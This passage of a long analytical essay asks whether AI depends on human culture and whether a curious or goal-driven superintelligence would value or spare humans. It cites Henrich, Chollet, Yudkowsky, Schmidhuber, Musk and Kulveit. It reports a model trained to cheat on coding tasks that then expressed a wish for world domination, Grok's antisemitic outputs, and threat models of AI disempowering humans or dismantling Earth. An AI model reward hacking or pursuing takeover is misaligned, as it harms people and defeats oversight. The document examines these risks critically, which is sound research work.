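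Later work weakens the evidence that children and chimpanzees perform equally well on physical tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. Apes have much larger brains, so the tasks may be too coarse to reveal differences in physical reasoning, including any between children and chimpanzees. In 2008, the primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues also objected that humans ran the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

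Still, chimpanzees do well against human adults in some contests. Collins (2016), reviewing the book in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, mentions that trained chimpanzees are often better than people at recalling the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. They can also converge faster on the best strategy in a simple guessing game. Whatever its exact size, the gap in raw ability seems too small to explain cities and vaccines without culture.

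### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet used a similar idea to argue against runaway AI progress in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly more capable than people designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is far behind. Chollet thinks this scenario treats intelligence as something inside a brain, when most of it is in books, computers, mathematics and institutions.

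A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," François Chollet writes. Very clever people today don't have proportionally exceptional power over the world, and he infers that a superhuman brain in the same surroundings wouldn't either. No individual could build an AI alone, because that takes a civilisation. He expects future AIs to contribute to civilisation as individuals do now, so that improvement continues at roughly the pace it always has. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and techne, the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools.

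In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, Yudkowsky accepts that children need other people to develop normally, but he thinks this is an accident of evolution. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light during childhood because light was always available, so there was no selection for a system that could develop without it. Children likewise always grew up around people. He argues that an engineer would not necessarily have to leave basic reasoning skills to be learned, even though evolution did.

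He also points to Go. People learn it from records of old games and from living teachers, and even the most talented person could not reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a general system, an "AGI Zero", couldn't do the same for science, since human civilisation also had no outside teacher and "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play". Chollet may be right that any mind needs some experience, but that doesn't show that it needs a lot, or that it needs thirty years to get it when three days might be enough. An argument that no mind can greatly outdo its surroundings would also seem to rule out humans outdoing chimpanzees.

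Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about whether a hard limit exists. But his comparison with civilisation helps him less than it seems to, because civilisation's self-play took billions of people thousands of years in the real world, where a round of nardoo cooking takes weeks. A machine could skip most of that process by reading what those people wrote down. This is the easiest answer to Chollet, but it concedes Henrich's point, since the AI still depends on inherited culture even if it acquires it in months of pretraining instead of a childhood. Unwritten skills are the exception. A system that had read every explorer's journal from Cooper's Creek would know that nardoo made the men weak, but it might not find the Yandruwandha recipe in them.

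### Language models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group language models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, all of which let people use what others have learned. They think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a language model is. They also compare the models to markets. A price condenses a great deal of information about production into one number, and a language model condenses a large body of writing into something people can question in plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind.

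On this view, adding data and computing power to a language model improves access to human knowledge but doesn't create an independent investigator that can perceive the world, act on it and revise its beliefs. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could in principle do these things, but in 2025 they judged all existing attempts to be very far from human ability. Farrell and Shalizi restated the thesis in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which describes language models as simplified summaries of their training text, processed further so that they converse more naturally and can carry out complex tasks.

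That description fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as programming, where a model can learn something that wasn't in its training text. The model is then doing a little of the investigating that Farrell and colleagues attribute only to people and animals.

Gopnik had already tried to measure the difference between passing on knowledge and discovering it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models to solve problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot would work. In a separate "imitation" task, participants had to pick the object that went best with the compass, and the right answer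 was the ruler.

| | Imitation: correct | Innovation: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Earlier language models were nearly as good as people at associating objects but worse at finding new uses for them. Newer models closed most of that gap within about a year. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems that models could not have seen before, and added a second misleading option to each. The right answers included sweeping a floor with a wig and carrying water in a swimming cap. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess each object before choosing, it got 85% right, less than a percentage point below 100 British adults. With nine options instead of four, people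 scored 79%, GPT-4o 71% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65%, but here the researchers did not ask the models to assess each object separately.

Gjerde and colleagues also noticed that in the 2023 study the gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. GPT-4o still failed one problem. When asked to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, it chose a peeler, while 80% of people chose a ruler. People may know from handling rulers and cucumbers that a thin, hard edge will go through something soft. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

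A multiple-choice question about teapots tests whether someone can imagine a new use, which is very different from discovering a fact that nobody knew. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a better test of discovery. Researchers showed children a virtual machine that lit up when certain blocks, or combinations of blocks, were on it. Even four-year-olds experimented and worked out the rule. Language models that received the same evidence in words struggled.

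In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), researchers let language models experiment with a similar machine. The models readily found rules in which any one of several blocks sets it off, but often missed rules that require two blocks together. Adults have the same bias, and young children have less of it. The models may have inherited this bias, along with knowledge, from adults' writing.

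### Patel puts Henrich's case to Sutton

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel raised Henrich's argument as an objection to learning from experience alone. His example was Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no individual could reason them all out, so each generation has to learn it by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed that such culture helps distinguish people from other animals. But he regarded it as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that both share, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

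A listener commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website offered a way to reconcile Sutton's view with Henrich's. The listener argued that someone had to learn to hunt seals before anyone could copy the skill, so imitation makes learning much faster but produces no new knowledge. Henrich would doubt that any one person learned it first, since he thinks skills like this build up from many people's small changes. But those changes are also trial and error, done by a whole population. Henrich's account therefore gives some support to Sutton's view of where knowledge comes from, while suggesting that a single learner would produce it very slowly.

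They also disagreed about whether imitation gives an AI a useful starting point. Patel argued that pretraining on human text gives a model good initial beliefs, which it can improve through experience. Sutton replied that initial beliefs need some truth to approximate, and that for a model without a goal, there is no truth about which actions are right or wrong.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on Sutton*, written a week later, Patel argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are complementary and continuous. Predicting the next token is like a one-token episode of trial and error in which the human text determines the reward. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to reach better sources of energy. He expects that AI systems will eventually learn in Sutton's way and that language models will help build them. Results so far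 favour Patel about the starting point, since even DeepSeek-R1-Zero began its trial and error from a model pretrained on human text.

### The people inside a pretrained model

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the interview in a post called *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He doubts that even animals are good examples of learning from scratch, because evolution equips a newborn zebra to run soon after birth. A neural network has no such ancestry, so developers pretrain it on human documents as a crude replacement for evolution. Karpathy calls the resulting systems ghosts. They are statistical distillations of human writing, and he thinks they may be a different kind of intelligence from that of animals.

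Predicting human writing well requires some model of the writers. The next line of an angry letter depends on who is angry and why, and a physics student's mistakes differ from a physicist's. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a total of 1,296 children aged one to six. Each simulated child answered questions that test whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. Older simulated children gave more accurate answers in more complex language. Both models evidently had some idea of what children of different ages don't understand.

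Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed in *The persona selection model* (2026) that a network learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of real and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

This would explain why a model that researchers trained to cheat on programming tasks also began to express a desire for world domination. In human writing, a person who secretly cheats tends to have other bad traits, so the training seems to have made a generally malicious character more likely. When researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the wider change mostly disappeared, because someone who cheats on request isn't necessarily malicious.

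If the account is correct, a language model depends on human culture for its character as well as for its knowledge of chemistry and grammar. Anthropic leaves open how complete the account is, including whether a network might have goals outside the assistant character. Extended reinforcement learning could also move a system further from any character that people have written.

### Machines that learn from machines

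Henrich's argument does not require the earlier generations to be human. An AI that needed human culture to get started might later learn mostly from other AIs, just as chemists today learn little directly from alchemists.

In some ways machines should be better at cumulative culture than people. One program can copy another's connection strengths exactly, which makes α zero in Henrich's equation, so even a tiny population would never lose a skill through bad copying. But exact copying also removes the variation, β, that improvement depends on. A machine culture would need some way to produce new ideas and some way to recognise the good ones.

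In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this *model collapse*. It happens because sampling errors compound. Each model's output contains slightly too few rare things, so the next model learns that they are even rarer, and eventually they vanish.

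In this experiment, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. This avoided the collapse in their language-model experiments. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose training on one batch of data adds an error with variance *v*. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after *n* generations is *n* × *v*. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/*i* of the data at generation *i*, so its error counts for 1/*i* as much and adds variance *v*/*i*². The total is *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which never exceeds about 1.64*v*.

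Keeping the old data prevents decay, but it doesn't add any knowledge. To add knowledge, something outside the models has to sort good output from bad. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) does this with computer programs. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, software scores the results, and the system keeps the best ones to build on in the next round. This led to a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood since 1969. Like Henrich's process, AlphaEvolve involves variation, selection and inheritance, and a machine wrote every new program. People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring software, and the language model had learned to program from human code.

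Machines can also form social conventions. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) put language-model agents in groups of 24 or more and paired them at random. In each round, both agents in a pair picked a name from a list, and they earned points if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and didn't know they were in a larger group, but whole groups still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference, and a committed minority could switch a group to a different name. The experiment is evidence that machines can have customs of their own, but it doesn't show that those customs would accumulate into knowledge, because agreeing on a name is far simpler than preserving a technique that took many steps to develop.

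In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has tended to serve human interests partly because it depended on people to create it, spread it and take part in it. A song that no person likes dies out. If AI systems write the songs, choose which ones to promote and make up much of the audience, this check weakens, and culture could drift toward whatever spreads best among machines, even if no AI intends it.

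People could resist by continuing to pay for things they like, including things other people make, and companies that wanted their money would have to keep pleasing them. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection could fail because the economy would be changing in the same way. If AI systems did most of the work, people's wages would account for a smaller share of the money a song could earn, and companies would have less reason to care whether people liked it.

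## The case that a curious AI would value humans

An AI that no longer needed people as teachers, workers or customers might still find them interesting. Schmidhuber has the most precise theory of what that interest would be, and Musk has made a similar idea the safety strategy of his company xAI.

### Curiosity as compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats understanding as a kind of compression. A film of falling apples contains millions of numbers, but someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can reproduce most of them from a short rule and each apple's starting point. Schmidhuber's artificial agent stores everything it has ever observed and runs a compressor, a program that looks for shorter ways to describe that history. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent earns a reward equal to the number of bits it has saved:

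reward = *C*(old compressor, *h*) − *C*(new compressor, *h*).

Here *h* is the agent's whole history so far, and *C* is the number of bits a compressor needs to describe it. The old and new compressors must be compared on the same history, because testing the new one on a longer history would make it look worse than it is. In one variant, *C* also includes the logarithm of the time it takes to unpack the description, so halving that time lowers *C* by one bit.

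Suppose the agent watches a light flash 10,000 times, alternating between red and green. Before it notices the pattern, it needs 10,000 bits to record the sequence, one for each flash. Afterwards it needs only a rule of perhaps 100 bits, so it earns a reward of 9,900, the number of bits saved. Another 10,000 flashes earn it nothing, because its rule already predicts them perfectly. If a coin toss decides each colour instead, the agent still needs 10,000 bits after studying the light, so it earns nothing however long it watches. Schmidhuber's own examples of agents that should get bored are one that always stays in the dark and one in front of a screen of white noise.

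Whether data is interesting therefore depends on the observer. The digits of π look random to a learner that only collects statistics, so it gains nothing from them, but a learner that can search for programs may find a short program that produces them all. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the agent's actions, favouring those that lead to data the agent can't compress yet but probably soon will. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains why babies play with toys, why scientists design experiments and why a listener gets tired of a song after hearing it ten times in a row.

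The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk about the theory, objected that much creativity does the opposite of reducing things to their essence. People who love a Jackson Pollock painting love the painting itself, even if a simple equation lies behind it. If that is right, human curiosity involves more than a drive for compression progress, and an AI with only that drive might ignore many things that fascinate people.

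### From compression to people

In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, a 2017 interview for The Hindu, Schmidhuber told Koshy that AIs smarter than people would be "super interested in us" and in their own origins as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. This follows from his theory if life and civilisation contain many patterns that such an AI has yet to learn.

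A newer version of the theory adds another reason. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) distinguish three cases when a learner meets a new object. The object may be noise. It may have a pattern of its own, which the learner can compress without learning about anything else. Or it may make the learner's earlier memories easier to compress, which is what they mean by "interesting in context".

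An AI pretrained on human text has a history that people wrote, so facts about people could explain much of it. Suppose it has stored 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2 Team used for its largest model, at 3 bits each. An insight into human behaviour that shortened this history by 1% would save 450 billion bits. The superlearner Ineffable wants to build would start without human text, so it would have no such history to explain. Even a pretrained AI could earn the whole reward from an archive, without studying living people.

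This kind of interest also runs out. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the longer an idealised learner has worked on something without progress, the less progress it should expect, and that its chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially. They found the same trend in experiments with three very simple computing systems. Societies are far more complicated, so nobody can say how long humans would stay interesting. New events, such as elections, would not be enough to keep an AI's attention, because the AI is rewarded only for events that reveal patterns it hasn't already learned.

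Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest in humans. He told Koshy that in the long run they would be much more interested in other AIs and would emigrate into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, another 2017 interview, he compared them to frogs, which are mostly interested in other frogs. In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he again predicted that AIs would move into space and said that humans won't be able to follow.

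At that point people would have to rely on the AIs' indifference. Schmidhuber argues that humans don't set out to exterminate ants, even though we are smarter than they are, and that the beings to fear are those that want the same things we do. He also admits that people have accidentally wiped out many species. People often did so by taking over the land those species lived on. An AI that needed materials to get to space would find the nearest ones on Earth.

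### Musk's maximally curious AI

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic. He proposed instead a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023), and added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars.

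Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming in a moral code, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He was also worried about the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's evil counterpart in the Super Mario games, in which a system that has learned exactly what good behaviour is may need only a small push to do the opposite. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that this happens much. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and it did not start praising Hitler. He adds that if the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because an AI that had learned to be curious could flip into one that preferred boring moon rocks. The cheating model that began to express a desire for world domination is closer to what Musk feared, but researchers had trained that model to behave badly.

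In a February 2026 interview with Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison, Musk said he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, people could still try to give it the right values. He also predicted that most future intelligence will be AI, and said he regards the survival of intelligence as good in itself. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi (2026) calls Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best" and concludes that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive. If Musk is right about control, nobody could correct a curious AI later, so its interest in people would have to be the right kind from the start and last.

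Musk's comparison with Mars is sound but incomplete. A learner could probably discover more on a planet with forests and cities than on one of rock and dust, but a superhuman AI could also build new things to be curious about.

### The hidden seed

Yudkowsky raised this problem with Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in the Q&A after the talk that The New Atlantis covered. He and Soares repeat it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI that wants simple explanations for complicated observations would not need people or art, because it could build devices that each turn a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking data and then reveal the seed.

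Suppose a device expands a 256-bit seed into a stream of one billion bits. While the seed is secret, the AI has to store the whole stream, because finding the seed by guessing could take up to 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. Then the device displays the seed. At first, the stream and the seed together take up 1,000,000,256 bits. Once the AI uses the seed to reproduce the stream, it needs to store only the seed and the rule for expanding it. If the rule takes 10,000 bits, the AI saves 999,990,000 bits, and that saving is its reward. Counting the time needed to run the rule hardly changes this, since even a trillion steps add only about 40 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that a human lifetime of sensory input could be stored at about 100,000 bits per second, and at that speed the AI would need less than three hours to watch the stream.

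No other source of data could yield much more reward than the device. An agent can always store a new bit as it is, so each bit it observes takes up at most one bit of storage, and the agent earns reward only when that storage shrinks. Its lifetime reward therefore can't exceed the number of bits it observes, apart from a small allowance for the compressor it started with. The device yields 99.999% of this maximum. People would yield much less, because a lot of what they do is predictable in advance and takes almost no storage, and much of the rest, such as the exact timing of a blink, may never become predictable.

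Whether the device would keep rewarding the AI depends on what counts as a compressor, which Schmidhuber leaves open. The old and new compressors must work on the same history, which now includes the revealed seed. Schmidhuber's simplest measure of performance is the length of a program that reproduces this history. Under this measure Yudkowsky's objection works, because the new program contains only the seed where the old one contained the full stream, and each new seed therefore gives the AI a reward of nearly a billion bits.

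But Schmidhuber also describes compressors as general methods for finding patterns, which an agent can apply to any data. After one device, the AI's method would include expanding a revealed seed. When the next device displayed its seed, the method could use it just as well before learning from that device as after, so the reward would be zero. The devices would become as boring as the alternating light. The AI could build devices with less familiar rules, such as one that prints the digits of an obscure constant and then its formula, but those would also stop producing reward once the method had learned to run any formula it was shown.

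Schmidhuber's definition is therefore more robust than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, provided the compressor is a general method. But this does not give people a special place in the AI's plans, because the AI could look for patterns new to it in pure mathematics or in simulated worlds with strange laws, without any humans. The 2026 version of the theory may be more exposed to the objection, because a seed that shrinks a billion stored bits is a good example of an object that makes old memories easier to compress.

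### Better options than people

Yudkowsky and Soares think Schmidhuber and Musk both make the mistake of noticing that humans would satisfy an AI's preference without asking what would satisfy it best. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they give the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical and humans make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something far more symmetrical and build factories that make wheels more efficiently than a civilisation does. Even if it specifically wanted symmetrical humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

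Humans have done something like this to chickens. Nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs than hens, so hens have survived, many of them in terrible conditions on factory farms. Farmers have also bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some of the birds can't walk. Chickens get better treatment where somebody with power cares about the chickens as well as the eggs.

Another of their examples is an experiment from the late 1970s, in which the biologist Michael J. Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae, rather than simply eating less, as a person might have hoped. Breeding involves no reasoning, whereas an AI that had learned from human writing might reject a solution that people would find horrible. But it would do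 so because of some value other than curiosity.

The efficiency argument applies most strongly to an AI that pursues a single goal as far as it can. An AI with many goals might not care much whether people were the best possible way to satisfy any one of them. Keeping people could also take few resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with a solar system to work with could leave the planet alone and lose very little. It would still need a reason to leave even that much unused, and compression progress is a poor one, because the AI eventually gets bored with everything it can understand.

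### Building the right kind of curiosity

Developers who wanted a curious AI would have to turn curiosity into a reward signal. Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, because he assumed a large error meant there was something to learn. In 1991 he pointed out that noise produces large errors forever, so the agent would keep going back to it. He proposed rewarding improvements in the predictor instead. He added a model that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change, and it could learn that noise changes the predictor very little in the long run.

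Prediction error is easier to measure, and other researchers kept using it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents to play video games using only this reward, not the games' scores, and the agents made good progress in many of them. The team then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Each new picture was unpredictable and therefore rewarding, so agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly. This is known as the noisy-TV problem.

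In most later methods, an object stops being interesting once the learner has nothing more to learn from it. Some measure how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs. Others train several models and reward the agent for finding things the models predict differently. If the models are trained on enough static, they all learn to predict the same average grey, and the reward disappears. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think the bigger remaining problem is that most of these methods measure progress only after the agent has spent the effort, but an agent with limited time has to guess beforehand what will be worth studying.

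An agent that ignores noise could still have the wrong kind of curiosity. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI for everything it does that seems curious, and that it goes on to discover lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. Several goals would produce this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by destroying the solar system, so that it could be sure nothing was left to know. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because new people would complicate matters. Alexander suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something very boring would score extremely high. The seed device may be such a case for compression progress.

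He would prefer an AI that follows orders. Companies can test obedience every day in ordinary products, while it isn't clear how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. Also, if Musk ordered an obedient AI to be curious and it started dissecting people, Musk could tell it to stop. By 2026, Musk apparently did not expect anyone to have that power over a vastly more intelligent AI.

xAI's chatbot Grok has already shown how hard it is to get the behaviour a company intends. In 2025, after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself MechaHitler and made antisemitic accusations. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares say this happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. It is only modest evidence about curiosity, since an instruction in a prompt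 is very different from a goal that an AI acquires in training. But xAI was trying to do something much simpler than make an AI curious about humanity forever, and it failed.

Language models may offer a better way, because they are trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting. Researchers have used them to choose worthwhile tasks for other agents, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice. People are very curious about other people, so an AI that learned what is interesting from human writing might be curious about people too. This is probably the most promising version of Musk's plan. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that human taste would suit a more advanced system, because a very different learner may learn nothing from what is new to a human. They leave open the possibility that humans and AIs will eventually agree on what is interesting.

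### What an interested AI would do with people

An AI that found humans more interesting than anything else it could study or build might still treat them badly. Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

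The AI might also be interested in the wrong part of us. Alexander suggests that if fingerprints turned out to be harder to explain than food culture, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals and run simulations, most of them crude. Once it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

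Crude simulations would teach a curious AI little about people, because they would contain only the patterns it already knew how to put in. A simulated resident in SimCity, for example, will never invent a religion. Living people might invent one, but so might detailed copies of human brains, which the AI could restart as often as it liked. If those copies were conscious, the AI's curiosity would give it no reason to treat them well.

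The best reason for a curious AI to leave people free is that interference would spoil what it was trying to observe. A biologist who wants to know how baboons live in the wild learns more by following them than by caging them. An AI that wanted to know how civilisations develop, perhaps as a guide to what aliens might be like, could leave ours alone for the same reason. That would protect people from captivity and experiments but not from war or famine, which the AI might especially want to observe, just as a biologist studying how baboons cope with drought has a reason not to give them water.

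## The case that any AI would have practical reasons to study humans

An AI with no curiosity might still study people if the knowledge helped it get something else. In 2012, a participant in an online discussion of AI risk made an ambitious version of this argument, about an AI that wants only to own as many gold atoms as possible. The AI would spread through space to collect matter, and it might meet aliens who want the same matter. It would do better in that meeting if it already had some idea of what aliens are like. The only technological civilisation it could examine is the one that built it, so it would preserve and simulate human history and study its own origins closely.

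The commenter expected this of a broad range of superintelligences, though not of 99% of those that people are likely to build. The argument doesn't assume that the AI has human values, because a rival can frustrate almost any goal that requires resources. This reason to study humans could also outlast an AI's need to model people to deal with them, which ends once people have no power over it. The commenter thought humans might remain useful evidence for billions of years.

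That timescale fits one picture of the universe, which the economist Robin Hanson describes in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*. In his account, civilisations start out primitive, expand for a few billion years and then meet one another. An AI in such a universe would have a very long time to prepare, and would not have to learn everything from people alive today.

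### What human origins could teach

Any aliens that expand through space may well have built AIs, and those AIs might be in charge. Humans would then be only indirect evidence about them. But an alien AI's goals probably depend on who made it and how, and humans are the only case in which an AI could trace that process from the first cells to the first computers.

One example of a technological species can't show whether hands, long childhoods or life in groups are necessary for technology or just happened to come with it on Earth. It is also weak evidence of how often intelligence evolves, because any civilisation that looks back on its past will find that intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

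Some steps happened more than once, though, and these are more informative. Biologists call it *convergent evolution* when separate lineages independently arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image, but their last common ancestor had no such eye. Crows and apes both make tools, although their lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. Ants were farming fungus tens of millions of years before people planted crops. If these solutions evolved repeatedly on Earth, they could plausibly evolve elsewhere, so an AI might expect many aliens to have something like eyes and tools.

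Cumulative culture on the human scale seems to have developed in only one surviving lineage. It may be very improbable, or the first species to develop it may have taken over the planet before another had a chance. The human case alone isn't enough to tell which.

The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both developed farming, cities, writing and states. An AI could infer that creatures with human minds develop these fairly reliably, given enough time and a suitable climate. It could not infer the same about creatures that live alone or in hives, because the people in both places had the same kind of brain.

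### Rival sources of evidence

Other participants in the 2012 discussion doubted that humans would be worth the effort. One listed alternatives that might take fewer resources or be more informative. The AI could study other AIs, which would exist anyway, design new forms of life to test its hypotheses, experiment on animals to see how intelligence evolves, or raise a small number of humans under controlled conditions.

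The defender replied that an early war might destroy human history before anyone backed it up, and that studying only other species would leave out the most interesting part of the AI's own origin. The risk of war is a good reason to copy the evidence soon, but most of it is in genomes, fossils, ruins and documents, which an AI could preserve without keeping anyone alive.

Human history has one advantage over an experiment because humans evolved in an environment that nobody designed. An AI that designs new creatures to learn how intelligence arises has to choose their environment, so its own assumptions will influence the result. It could reduce this problem by running many experiments with very different assumptions, but it would still want at least one real case to check them against.

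An AI would also learn less and less as its study went on. If it uses simulated histories to estimate how often a civilisation destroys itself, its sampling error falls with the square root of the number of histories. Going from 10,000 histories to a million takes 100 times as much computing but makes the estimate only ten times more precise. For this reason, one critic expected an interstellar civilisation to spend a tiny portion of its resources on studying possible aliens. Another thought a single human generation would provide more than enough data.

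A tiny portion could still be a great deal by human standards, but it would not necessarily give people good lives. The same critic pointed out that an AI trying to predict hostile aliens has no reason to protect the welfare or lifespan of simulated people, brains in vats or the inhabitants of a staged world. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, so an accurate historical simulation would probably include poor health and short lives. A curious AI might at least avoid interfering with people in order to see what they do, but an AI trying to answer a particular question can stop the simulation as soon as it has the answer.

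### Eighty kilograms

Keeping records of people would cost far less than keeping the people. The following figures are illustrative assumptions. Suppose a detailed record of one person takes 10^16 bits, which would allow 100 bits for each of 10^14 connections between brain cells. Suppose also that the AI can store 10^21 bits in a gram of material. Then

8 × 10^9 people × 10^16 bits = 8 × 10^25 bits, and

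8 × 10^25 bits ÷ 10^21 bits per gram = 80,000 grams.

Records of everyone alive would weigh 80 kilograms, about as much as one adult. Either assumption behind this estimate could easily be wrong, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If each person needed a million times more storage, the archive would weigh 80,000 tonnes, still less than the largest ships. Scanning everyone would also take resources, but the AI would have to do it only once.

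Keeping people alive in their present numbers means keeping a planet habitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, it would lose only about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output, but that is still about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. In just over 40 seconds, Earth receives as much energy as the 80-kilogram archive would release if the AI could convert the archive's entire mass into energy.

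Sunlight may not be the largest part of what an AI would give up by leaving Earth intact. Earth makes up roughly 0.2% of the mass of the planets, a share millions of times larger than its share of the Sun's light. An AI that started on Earth would also build its first factories there, so sparing the planet could slow it down when speed mattered most.

An AI might still consider this a small use of resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that once AIs are so far ahead that keeping humans takes only matter or computation, even a slight concern for human welfare might be enough for people to survive. It adds that the species facing extinction today are the ones that are costly to preserve. Yudkowsky replies that an amount being small isn't a reason to spend it. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't send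 that amount to everyone who asks. Rich people do give away much larger sums, but usually because they care about the recipients or their own reputation. The argument that humans need few resources therefore works best for an AI that already cares about them slightly, and the gold-collecting AI doesn't.

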